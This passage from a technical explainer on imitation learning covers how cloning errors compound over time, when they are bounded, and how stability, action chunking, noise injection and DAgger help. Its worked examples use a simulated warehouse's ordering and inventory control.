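| Total cost capped at a fixed $R$ | $R/n$ | $TR/n$ |
| Cost of up to 1 in every period | $T/n$ | $T^2/n$ |

These guarantees need a lot of data. With 1,000 candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, keeping the extra cost below 1 percent of $R$ takes about 8,500 runs. An optimiser can supply that many simulated months, but one planner would need 700 years. Real networks have far more than 1,000 possible settings, so the theorem is more useful for showing how losses scale than for predicting their size.

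Foster and colleagues rescaled rewards so that the total stayed the same as runs grew longer, and their results mostly matched the theory. In the Atari game Beamrider and in a simulated walking task, longer runs did not noticeably increase the clone's loss. The clone had the same network design as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. The loss did rise with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Longer strings of brackets required a more complex expert network, so the third condition failed.

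Human planners rarely meet the fourth condition. If the expert's choices are partly random, the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. When every period can cost up to 1, the number of runs needed can again grow with $T^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this in general.

When the expert acts randomly, $\varepsilon$ can also be misleading. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, describe an optimal expert that chooses at random between two equally good actions. A clone that always picks one of them disagrees with the expert half the time but performs just as well.

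### What asking the expert can add

Methods such as DAgger have the expert label the states the clone visits. Their main theoretical advantage was an error bound that grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$ when the expert can recover from a mistake with little added loss. Log-loss cloning now achieves linear growth without extra labels, provided it meets the conditions above.

Foster and colleagues also prove that on some problems every learner loses at least a constant times $T/n$, even if it can ask the expert what to do at every step. Their example has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and any wrong action adds at most 1 to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. No interactive method can therefore beat log-loss cloning across all problems of this kind.

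Interaction can still help a great deal in particular problems. If each period has its own rule, interaction replaces $R$ in the bound with the cost of recovering from one mistake. It also helps when an expert's behaviour is hard to copy but easy to correct. For example, a planner might pick each Monday's order by an elaborate random pattern and then use Tuesday's order to correct the stock level. A pure cloner has to learn the Monday pattern, which may take a huge number of runs, while a learner that can ask for help only has to learn the Tuesday correction. Foster and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large in a two-step problem like this, though they call their example somewhat contrived.

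The case for interaction is stronger when recorded actions contain errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies settings where an expert's recorded actions are noisy and the noise also affects later states. Offline cloning can then need exponentially more data as the horizon grows, while a learner that queries the expert along the way avoids this. One reason may be that error-free runs become rare as runs get longer. If 5 percent of actions are corrupted, about 21 percent of 30-step runs contain no corruption, but only 0.6 percent of 100-step runs do.

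The comparison also depends on how labeling effort is measured. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, while *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts annotation effort and proves that interactive learners can beat cloning on that measure. This better suits a firm whose planner has time to label a few selected days but not a whole month.

### When the clone cannot represent the expert

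The policy class must contain the expert, and this condition is the most likely to fail in practice. The network may be too small, or the expert may use information that the clone does not receive. Researchers call this failure misspecification.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) analyzes log-loss cloning when no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. It measures error as a squared distance between the clone's and the expert's distributions over complete runs. Part of this error shrinks as the number of runs grows. The rest is roughly $T\log W$ times the smallest error that any policy in the class could achieve, where $T$ is the horizon and $W$ limits how far the expert's action probabilities can exceed the clone's. More demonstrations do not remove this dependence on the horizon. According to the bound in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*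 (2025), a different estimator avoids the extra factor, but it still cannot do better than the best policy in the class.

Only part of this loss comes from compounding. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a recent finding that misspecification limits what a learner can get from offline data even with only one decision. It also describes a possible remedy, learning the long-run cost of each action instead of the expert's choices. An expert may choose between near-equal orders in a complicated way even though the costs of those orders follow a simple pattern. If the learner can represent the costs, it can imitate efficiently without representing the expert's policy, but this result requires the learner to interact with the system. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) examines this trade-off between representing policies and values.

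### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues sort these cases by whether the clone can represent the expert and whether the expert's demonstrations include the states that the clone will reach.

In the easy regime, the clone can represent the expert, so enough data drives $\varepsilon$ towards zero and plain cloning is sufficient. Spencer and colleagues tested cloning on seven standard control tasks with 25 expert runs each, and in nearly every task it scored within the expert's margin of variation. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to reveal the compounding errors that engineers see in self-driving cars.

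In what they call the Goldilocks regime, the clone cannot represent the expert, so some error always remains. But the expert visits every state at least occasionally, and the clone visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. Cloning then costs at most

$$\min\,(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon)$$

more than the expert, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose the expert runs out of stock on one day in 100 and the clone on one day in ten, and no other state is more over-represented. Then $C=10$. With $u=1$, $T=30$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound falls from 9 to 3.

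A simulator can remove the factor $C$ without new labels. The builder runs the clone in simulation to see which states it reaches, gives more weight to demonstrations from those states, retrains and repeats. In this example, each recorded stockout would count about ten times. If the weights were exact, the extra cost would be at most $Tu\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ now measured on the reweighted demonstrations. The method suits inventory because a simple simulator can replay recorded demand, but the demonstrations must include some stockouts to reweight.

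In the hard regime, the clone cannot represent the expert and reaches states that the expert never visits, so no weighting of the existing data lets it learn how to recover. Spencer and colleagues say that error growth of order $T^2\varepsilon$ is then inevitable in the worst case unless the expert labels new states.

Even those labels may not be enough if a clone keeps missing the supply contract in some runs. Labels for the empty days that follow are useless because no later order can refill the shelves. Here $u$ is as large as $T$, so the interactive bound is also quadratic in $T$. Spencer and colleagues warn that hiding part of the state can also make a problem unsolvable, even for DAgger. A clone asked to match the orders of a planner who knows future demand would face such a problem.

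### What a low error rate supports

A builder who knows only $\varepsilon$ can use $T^2\varepsilon$ as a worst-case limit if costs are capped and the expert is deterministic. Grouping the held-out decisions by run gives a tighter limit without more data. If the clone matches the expert throughout 300 independent held-out runs, the builder can be about 95 percent confident that $\rho$ is below 1 percent. For 30-day runs, that limits the expected extra cost to 0.3 times the highest possible daily cost. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 percent over the same 9,000 decisions could give a limit anywhere from 0.3 to 9 times that daily cost, depending on how the mistakes were spread across runs.

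The average error rate counts every mistake equally, so it also helps to look at which decisions the clone gets wrong. An extra pallet that sells the next day costs little, while a missed contract can cost a month of sales. When the clone sets a quantity instead of choosing from a list, exact agreement is usually impossible, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that compounding can be much worse.

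All of these guarantees also assume that demand stays the same. If it changes, the side-by-side proof still works, but $\varepsilon$ must be the clone's disagreement rate on the states the expert would reach under the new demand, which the old held-out runs do not measure.

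## How errors grow when actions are quantities

A clone almost never matches an order quantity exactly. If a planner orders 30 units and the clone's network outputs 30.2, the clone is wrong under a measure that counts any difference as a disagreement, and it will be wrong again on nearly every other day. The side-by-side argument behind the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is then useless, because the two warehouses differ from the first day. More demonstrations don't help because, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, a learner can estimate a function to within about $1/n$ from $n$ exact samples and still get its exact value wrong almost everywhere.

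Rounding orders to whole pallets would make the actions discrete again, but it would add a rounding error to each order. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the loss from this rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided that the system is stable and the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the state. So even with rounding, we still need to know how the system responds to small errors.

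### Damping and amplification

Let $x_t$ be the gap between the clone's state and the expert's, for example in units of stock. Each period the system multiplies the existing gap by $\rho$, and the clone adds a new action error of 0.01:

$$x_{t+1} = \rho x_t + 0.01, \qquad x_0 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_T = 0.01\,\frac{1-\rho^T}{1-\rho}$$

or simply $0.01\,T$ when $\rho = 1$.

| Multiplier $\rho$ | Gap after 10 periods | After 30 | After 100 |
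|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 11.8 | about 4 million |

The clone makes the same error of 0.01 per period in every row, so the held-out error could be identical in all three cases.

Control engineers call a system exponentially stable if the effect of a single disturbance shrinks at least as fast as $C\rho^t$, for some $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ below 1. The constant $C$ allows the effect to grow for a while before it fades. Incremental stability applies the same idea to any two runs of the system, with states $x$ and $x'$ and actions $u$ and $u'$:

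$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\| .$$

If the two runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than $\delta$, their states never differ by more than $C\delta/(1-\rho)$, however long the runs last.

A system can be stable in open loop, when a fixed list of actions drives it, or in closed loop, when a policy reacts to the state. A hanging weight is stable in open loop because it settles by itself, but a broom balanced on a palm stays up only if the hand keeps reacting. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is stable in closed loop with the clone, the extra cost is at most a constant times the clone's total error on the expert's states. However, the clone may not be stable in closed loop even if the expert is.

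### How a clone can destabilise a stable system

In this setting, the expert is deterministic and its actions change smoothly with the state. The learner has $n$ recorded runs of $H$ periods, doesn't know the system's equations, and can't test actions on the system. The system is exponentially stable both with and without the expert's control. This case looks easy because the system would stay stable even if the controller did nothing.

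The proof relies on two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. Each has two state variables, $x$ and $y$, and two actions, $u$ and $v$. With the parameter that the researchers later used in their simulation, the systems are

$$\text{A:}\quad x' = 1.125x + 0.1875y + u, \qquad y' = -0.1875x + 0.75y + v,$$
$$\text{B:}\quad x' = -0.969x + 0.1875y + u, \qquad y' = 0.75y + v.$$

Each system has its own expert, which brings $x$ to zero in one step and keeps it there. While $x$ is zero, both experts choose $u = -0.1875y$ and $v = 0$, and $y$ shrinks by a quarter each period. The recordings from A and B are therefore identical, and they do not show how to respond when $x$ is not zero.

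A clone that copies the recorded response to $y$ must still respond to $x$ in some way. Near zero, a smooth policy is approximately linear, so its action is about $u = ax - 0.1875y$ for some number $a$. The terms in $y$ cancel, so $x$ evolves independently of $y$.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The clone multiplies $x$ by | $1.125 + a$ | $-0.969 + a$ |
| Values of $a$ that make $x$ shrink | −2.125 to −0.125 | −0.031 to 1.969 |

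The two ranges don't overlap, so whatever $a$ the learner picks, $x$ grows in at least one of the systems. The best compromise still lets it grow by 4.7 percent a period, or about a hundredfold in 100 periods. This growth comes from copying the expert's response to $y$. In system A, $x$ would grow by 12.5 percent a period on its own, but $y$ pulls it down, so the system is stable without any control. The expert's response to $y$ cancels that pull. The expert stays stable because it also corrects $x$ directly, but that correction never appears in the clone's training data.

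Something must first push $x$ away from zero. In the full construction, half of the runs start in a region where the right action is a complicated curve that the learner can only estimate. The estimation error, $\varepsilon_n$, is the first deviation. For any learning method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, at least one system in the family then gives an expected extra cost of at least

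$$c\,\min\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the policy can be. The factor $1.05^H$ is 4.3 after 30 periods and 131 after 100. The result also covers learners that know the cost function, and policies that add the same random noise in every state. Two copies of such a policy can use the same noise, which then cancels out of the difference between their states.

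Errors compound worse if the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, with enough state variables, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid error growth of order $2^H\varepsilon_n$, up to a cap, even if its policy is random or discontinuous, or uses the whole history.

### Exceptions, and a simulation

The lower bound for stable systems depends on the policy having one fixed slope near zero, and Simchowitz and colleagues show several ways around this in a simpler problem. Suppose $x_{t+1} = \pm 1.2\,x_t + u_t$, where the sign is fixed but unknown. A policy $u = ax$ multiplies $x$ by either $1.2 + a$ or $-1.2 + a$ at each step, so for at least one of the signs, $x$ grows by a factor of at least 1.2. A policy that alternates between $u=-1.2x$ and $u=1.2x$ brings $x$ to zero within two steps. If the first action has the wrong sign, $x$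 grows to 2.4 times its size, and the second action then cancels it. A policy with memory can instead infer the sign from how the system responded to its first action.

Choosing between the same two actions by coin toss also usually works. After ten periods, the deviation remains in only one run in 1,024, but there it is over 6,000 times its original size. Even a deterministic policy without memory can succeed if its response switches sign over ever narrower bands as $x$ approaches zero, which is why the theorem requires smoothness.

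Better data can also help. If the expert stabilises the system and its demonstrations are spread smoothly over a region around its usual path, the error from ordinary cloning of a smooth policy grows only in proportion to the horizon. The demonstrations then include the expert's responses to small deviations in every direction.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-variable version of system A. They trained each policy on 8,192 expert runs and tested it on runs of up to 32 periods, from 80 starting points across five training seeds. As the ordinary clone trained, its validation loss fell but its error in use rose. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but ended up better than all of them, because the effects of the random errors faded in the stable system. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random start, beat the ordinary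 clone, and did better still when they executed four or eight actions between observations. The researchers built this system to be hard, so the results show that such a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in practice.

Before these results, researchers had tried to build stability into the training. Tu and colleagues (2022) studied how the degree of incremental stability affects the amount of data that imitation needs, and Pfrommer and colleagues (2022) gave conditions under which errors stay small. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) criticise the first for requiring a subroutine that guarantees stability, and the second for requiring information about how the expert's action changes with the state, as well as the action itself.

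A milder approach is to add a penalty for instability to the training loss, as Stable-BC does for robots. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports an average success rate across 51 robot tasks of 9.8 percent for Stable-BC, compared with 0.5 percent for plain cloning that predicts one action at a time.

### Executing several actions at once

Action chunking means predicting the next $\ell$ actions from one observation and carrying them out without looking again. This seems careless, but between observations the clone cannot react badly to its own errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the system is stable in open loop and the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the expert is at most a constant times the clone's error on the expert's runs. The constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The required length is

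$$\ell > \frac{\log(\text{a polynomial in } L \text{ and } C)}{\log(1/\rho)},$$

where $L$ limits how strongly the policy reacts to the state, and $C$ and $\rho$ are the stability constants.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that each new observation can lead the clone to multiply an existing deviation by 5, and that the system multiplies the deviation by 0.9 in every period when the clone doesn't react. Over a chunk of 16 periods, the system shrinks the deviation by more than a factor of 5, so each chunk reduces it overall. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, three periods are enough, but with a factor of 1, no chunk is long enough.

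The theorem also assumes that the predicted actions are those of a policy that would be stable in some model of the system, though the model need not be accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not enforce this condition in their experiments and trained networks only to predict several actions.

They tested chunking on a simulated robot arm that assembles a tool frame and hangs a tool on it. The expert was deterministic, and both it and the clones saw the full state, so hidden information could not explain the results. Executing longer chunks raised the success rate far more than predicting long chunks and executing only the first action of each. Success fell again when the arm went about 1.5 seconds without a new observation. The arm's low-level controllers steer it towards each commanded position, which makes the system stable in open loop. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such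 controllers, and chunking made its performance much worse.

Later work has questioned whether stability is the main reason chunking helps. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues compared chunked policies with delayed ones in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026). Delayed policies choose a new action every period but base it on an observation from several periods earlier. The table gives success rates in percent for Libero-90, a set of 90 tasks, and for the tool-hanging task.

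| Policy | Libero-90 | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Chunked | 89.2 | 75.2 |
| Fixed delay | 94.0 | 51.6 |
| Random delay in each period | 93.6 | 71.8 |

Delayed policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so the better results on Libero-90 cannot come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation contains less of the clone's own accumulated error. They prove that, in one class of smooth systems, the error of a policy using current observations can grow as $2^H$, while with chunks or delays of $k$ periods it grows no faster than $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $H=30$ and $k=10$, these rates give about a billion and 1,331. For robots under position control, the rates are much closer, at $H^2$ and $H^2/k$.

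They also found that people pause at certain moments, for instance after gripping a drawer handle. A policy whose only input is the current image has no information about how long the pause has lasted. On the tool-hanging task, they attribute the rest of chunking's advantage to averaging, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) also reports strong results from randomly delayed policies and concludes that compounding errors alone may not explain the benefit of chunking.

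*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the stability assumption on twelve simulated robot tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the rest of the recorded actions and measured the deviation over the next 24 steps. The deviation clearly shrank from at most 5.5 percent of starting states and clearly grew from between 3 and 31 percent of them, depending on the task and the source of the runs. For the remaining states, either the deviation changed by less than a factor of two or the measurement was too noisy to tell.

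Most of the growth came early. In a cube-lifting task, 70 percent of the demonstration states counted as unstable over eight steps, but 21 percent did over 24. Letting the policy observe and replan at every step often stopped the deviation from growing but rarely shrank it. A single damping factor $\rho$ therefore describes these robots poorly, although the theorem may still explain part of the benefit.

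### Adding noise to the expert's actions

When the system is unstable on its own, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The next recorded action shows how the expert corrects the deviation caused by the noise. The builder collects all the data in one round, without running the clone, and mixes the noisy runs with ordinary ones.

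Zhang and colleagues assume that half the runs contain noise of size $\sigma$, that the expert stabilises the system, and that the system and both policies are smooth. They prove that the total squared deviation is then at most of order $T/\sigma^2$ times the clone's squared error on the mixed data, so it no longer grows exponentially. The noise doesn't need to reach every state because it enters through the actions, as the clone's errors do, and so pushes the state furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest.

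Both details of the recipe matter. On HalfCheetah, recording the intended actions improved the clone, but recording the noisy actions as if the expert had chosen them ruined it. The ordinary runs are necessary because noise can keep the system off the expert's exact path. For example, if the expert always returns the state to zero, noise in many dimensions almost always leaves the state some distance from zero, so a clone trained only on noisy runs may act wrongly at zero.

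On HalfCheetah and a simulated walking humanoid, the method did about as well as DAgger or better. Larger noise produced better clones until the expert could no longer handle it.

### Stock adds up past errors

A warehouse's stock is a running total. If orders don't respond to the stock level, a clone that orders half a unit too much every day has 15 extra units after 30 days. Random errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of half a unit partly cancel, leaving a typical gap of 2.7 units. Without spoilage or lost sales, a gap carries over in full from day to day, so the system's own multiplier is exactly 1. Spoilage lowers it, to 0.9 if a tenth of the stock perishes each day, and lost sales can also erase a gap when the shelves are empty. For durable goods with backlogged orders, a gap shrinks only if the ordering rule corrects it, so the chunking guarantee doesn't apply. If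 a clone fixed a week's orders in advance, its errors for the week would add up.

Demonstrations may not show how much damping the expert supplies. In the example warehouse, the rule of ordering yesterday's demand fits them as well as the expert's own rule does. Any mixture of the two,

$$Q_t = w\,(100 - \text{position}_t) + (1-w)\,D_{t-1},$$

fits the records perfectly. After an ordering error, however, this rule multiplies the gap by $1-w$ each day. With the expert's own rule, $w=1$, the gap is gone the next day, but $w=-0.2$ gives the multiplier of 1.2 that led to 11.8 in the first table.

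A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero weights learns $w=0.5$ if the builder first subtracts the average from each input, and a weight very close to 0 otherwise. Noise in the orders resolves this ambiguity. If the warehouse orders 33 units when the planner chose 30, the planner orders three fewer than usual the next day, and only $w=1$ fits that record.

Delays can turn a sensible correction into an unstable one. Suppose that the rule orders average demand plus a fraction $k$ of the shortfall in stock on hand, and ignores the stock already on order. *BULL-ODE* (2025) describes rules of this form, demand plus a partial correction, as standard in studies of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than demand. With a lead time of $L$ days, today's correction arrives $L$ days late, so the gap between stock and its target follows

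$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-L}.$$

Suppose $L=2$ and the stock starts ten units below target. With $k=0.3$, the stock overshoots the target by at most 2.6 units and then settles. With $k=1$, the warehouse orders ten extra units on each of three days before the first ten arrive. The stock is 20 units over target on day 5 and 40 units under on day 10, and on day 13 the rule gives a negative order.

The limit between these cases follows from trying solutions of the form $x_t = z^t$, which gives $z^{L}(z-1) = -k$. As $k$ rises from zero, the loop becomes unstable when a solution first reaches size 1, so set $z = e^{i\theta}$. The number $z-1$ has size $2\sin(\theta/2)$ and angle $\theta/2+\pi/2$. The left side has to equal a negative number, which has angle $\pi$, so $L\theta + \theta/2 + \pi/2 = \pi$ and $\theta = \pi/(2L+1)$. The loop is therefore stable for

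$$0 < k < 2\sin\frac{\pi}{2(2L+1)} = 2\cos\frac{L\pi}{2L+1}.$$

| Lead time in days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stable $k$ | 2 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.445 | 0.285 | 0.209 |

Just below the limit, the stock swings for a long time before it settles. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) gives a stricter condition that guarantees stability, $k \le L^L/(L+1)^{L+1}$. For a two-day lead time this bound is 0.148, and when $k$ is at or below it, the stock returns to its target without overshooting.

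A rule that corrects the inventory position avoids the problem because the position includes each order as soon as it is placed. The gap in position is multiplied by $1-k$ each day, which is stable for any $k$ between 0 and 2, whatever the lead time. This is one reason to include outstanding orders in the clone's observations. Without them, and if demand is independent from day to day, a linear clone of the example warehouse learns to correct a third of the shortfall in stock on hand. This correction is stable with the demonstrations' two-day lead time, but not if the lead time rises to five days. *Eliminating inventory drift in supply chains* also finds that uncertain delivery times can make order-up-to systems drift or become unstable.

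*Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) traces the use of control theory in this field to Simon's 1952 analysis of production control, and the addition of feedback on work in progress to a 1994 model. *Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts* (2024) shows that a linear rule that weighs stock on hand and stock on order separately is stable exactly when two numbers computed from the weights are both smaller than 1 in absolute value. Real orders cannot be negative, which limits the swings but makes the system nonlinear. Wang, Disney and Wang study stability under this constraint in *Stability analysis of constrained inventory systems*.

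Unlike the learner in the lower bounds, builders of inventory systems know how orders change stock, so they can calculate whether a clone damps its errors and reject it if it doesn't. For linear rules, the answer doesn't depend on demand. *Further insights into The stability of supply chains* notes that the forecasting method has no effect on stability, because forecasts enter the equations separately from the feedback on stock. But a neural network has no single $k$. It may correct a shortfall properly at the stock levels in its demonstrations and overreact, or hardly react, at levels it reaches only when demand changes.

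## Collecting the expert's corrections on the learner's own states (DAgger)

The builder can learn what the expert would order at unfamiliar stock levels by letting the clone run and asking the expert about the states it reaches. DAgger (dataset aggregation) is the standard procedure for this. Ross and colleagues designed it to replace two earlier methods. One trained a separate policy for every period, which is impractical over a long horizon. The other, SMILe, switched at random among a growing set of policies, some of them poor.

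### The loop

1. The expert runs the system, and the builder trains a first clone on the recorded decisions.
2. In round $i$, the clone and the expert run the system together. In each period the system carries out the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the clone's action otherwise.
3. The expert labels every state in the run with the action it would take there, even where the clone acted.
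4. The builder adds these pairs to all the earlier data, trains a new clone on the whole set and returns to step 2.
5. After $N$ rounds, the builder keeps the clone that performs best in validation.

Early clones make many mistakes and wander into states that a better clone would never reach. Letting the expert choose some of the actions limits this. A common schedule has the expert act with probability $\beta_i = p^{\,i-1}$ in round $i$, with $p$ below 1. The theory requires only that the average of the $\beta_i$ goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often works best.

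Even a small $\beta$ matters over a long run, because the probability that the clone acts alone for the whole run is only $(1-\beta)^T$. With $p=0.5$ and 30-day runs, this probability is 39 percent in round 6 and 97 percent in round 11.

Step 5 matters because the last clone is not always the best, and the theoretical guarantee covers the best clone in the sequence or one picked at random. The validation should be a closed-loop test.

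### One round in a warehouse simulator

In the example warehouse, the target is 100, customers wait when stock runs out, and the clone orders yesterday's demand. In the next round, the expert only labels states and places no orders, so $\beta=0$. On day 1, a small fitting error makes the clone order 27 units instead of 30.

| Day | Inventory position | Yesterday's demand | Clone's order | Expert's label | Today's demand |
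|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| 2 | 63 | 34 | 34 | 37 | 25 |
| 3 | 72 | 25 | 25 | 28 | 31 |
| 4 | 66 | 31 | 31 | 34 | 29 |

From day 2 on, the label is three units more than yesterday's demand, so the clone's rule no longer fits. A linear model retrained on all the data learns to order the full shortfall, which fits both the old data and the new. A neural network would need more than three such records. If the expert had acted on half the days, it would have closed the gap the first time it acted, leaving fewer examples of the gap to learn from.

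The simulator also has to record the right state. In Barati and Hu's benchmark, the simulator first cuts each order to what the supplier can ship, then moves deliveries, draws demand and calculates the costs. The observations count only shipped units as stock on the way. If the supplier ships 20 of the 27 units, the expert's next label should account for the seven that weren't shipped.

### The guarantee

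Let $\varepsilon$ now be the clone's disagreement rate on the states that the clone itself reaches. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at period $t$ and leaving the rest of the run to the expert. The most that one wrong action can add is

$$u = \max_{s,a,t}\,\big[Q^*_t(s,a) - Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s))\big].$$

Imagine that the clone runs the warehouse for a while and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover from the start of day $t$ to the end of it changes only who acts on day $t$. This adds at most $u$, and only if the clone disagrees with the expert that day. Moving the handover one day at a time from the start of the run to the end gives

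$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon .$$

The remaining task is to find a clone with a low $\varepsilon$ on its own states, which change whenever the clone changes. Ross and colleagues solve this with a result from online learning, where a learner picks a policy each round and only then sees that round's loss. The learner's regret is its average loss minus that of the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. With a no-regret method, this difference shrinks to zero.

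In DAgger, the loss in round $i$ is the clone's error on the states from that round's runs. Training on all the data so far picks the policy that would have done best on it, a strategy called follow-the-leader. If the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, the regret falls almost as fast as $1/N$. The clones' average error on their own states is then at most $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best single policy on all the collected states, plus a term that shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. At least one clone does no worse than this average, and after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

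With $T=30$, $u=1$ and $\varepsilon_N=0.01$, the main term is 0.3, compared with 9 in the bound for plain cloning. But this version of the theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the basic proof requires the number of rounds to grow as $u^2T^2$. A neural network's loss is also not bowl-shaped in its weights, so the theorem does not strictly cover most modern clones.

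The same handover argument applies to order quantities if each unit of ordering error adds at most $\kappa$ to the cost once the expert takes over. The extra cost is then at most $\kappa T$ times the clone's average absolute error on its own states. In the example warehouse, a missing unit costs 9 for one day and the expert replaces it in the next order, so $\kappa=9$ for small errors. An average error of half a unit therefore adds at most 135 over 30 days, or 4.5 a day.

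### Recoverability

A problem is recoverable if $u$ stays small no matter how long the run lasts. Ross and colleagues note that this happens when the expert can return within a few periods to roughly where it would have been without the mistake. For example, if the cost of a mistake halves every day, the total is at most twice the first day's cost. The table uses the example warehouse, with a holding cost of 1 and a shortage cost of 9 per unit per day.

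| Mistake | The expert's recovery | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering 10 units too few | Orders 10 more the next day | At most 90 |
| Ordering 300 units too many | Orders nothing for ten days | About 1,650 |
| Ordering 300 units too many of a product that then stops selling | None | 300 for every remaining day |

In the last case, as with the missed supply contract, $u$ grows with $T$, so the bound $uT\varepsilon$ is no better than the one for plain cloning. A cap on order size can lower $u$, because $u$ is a maximum over every action the clone could take.

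Foster and colleagues call the same quantity the recoverability parameter, $\mu$. For a finite policy class and a deterministic expert, they give DAgger a bound of order $\mu T\log|\Pi|/n$ after $n$ runs. Their bound for log-loss cloning is of order $T\log|\Pi|/n$ when the policy uses one rule for all periods and costs are at most 1 a period. Ignoring constants, DAgger's bound is better in that case only if $\mu$ is below 1.

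### One policy has to fit all the states

The guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon_N$ is small, that is, if some policy in the class can copy the expert well on the mixture of states from all the rounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also warns that DAgger's bounds depend on the loss achievable at the visited states and do not guarantee performance with finite data.

Suppose the clone is a straight-line function of the inventory position. The expert orders 30 units at a position of 70, 40 at 60, and nothing at 130, because orders can't be negative. A line fits the first two points exactly. Fitted to all three, it gives orders of 32.4, 37.9 and about zero, so adding the overstocked state (130) makes the clone worse on ordinary days. A more flexible model fixes this.

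### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear controller learned it from small images of the game. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Training the plain clone on more of the expert's laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. SMILe's controller still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's controller almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

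In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy cloned from its play often got stuck against one. Policies trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but they learned to get free after training on the expert's labels for those positions.

Mixing in the expert helped slightly here. Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,300, when $\beta$ halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert actions freed Mario when he got stuck at an obstacle early on, so the data covered more situations. Learning was much slower when $\beta$ fell by only 10 percent a round.

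The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the model's predictions affected its later inputs only because it used its guess for one letter to help predict the next. The model identified 83.6 percent of characters correctly with plain supervised training and 85.5 percent with DAgger.

### Who decides when the expert steps in

A person makes a worse DAgger expert than a program does. People steer a car by watching how it responds, but in DAgger it may not respond to their steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the driver take over whenever the car seems unsafe and keep control until it is safe again. Only the driver's actions during these takeovers are added to the training data.

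The researchers tested this on a road with parked cars as obstacles. Every method started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the clone took more control. They suspect that the apparent lag in the steering spoiled the driver's labels.

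Lag matters less in a warehouse, where a planner can study a saved state before answering. The delay before a mistake becomes visible is a bigger problem. With a two-day lead time, a bad order doesn't show up on the shelves for two days, so a planner who watches only the shelves always steps in late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that late takeovers taught policies to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. They trained a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of expert data with different delays. Its average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

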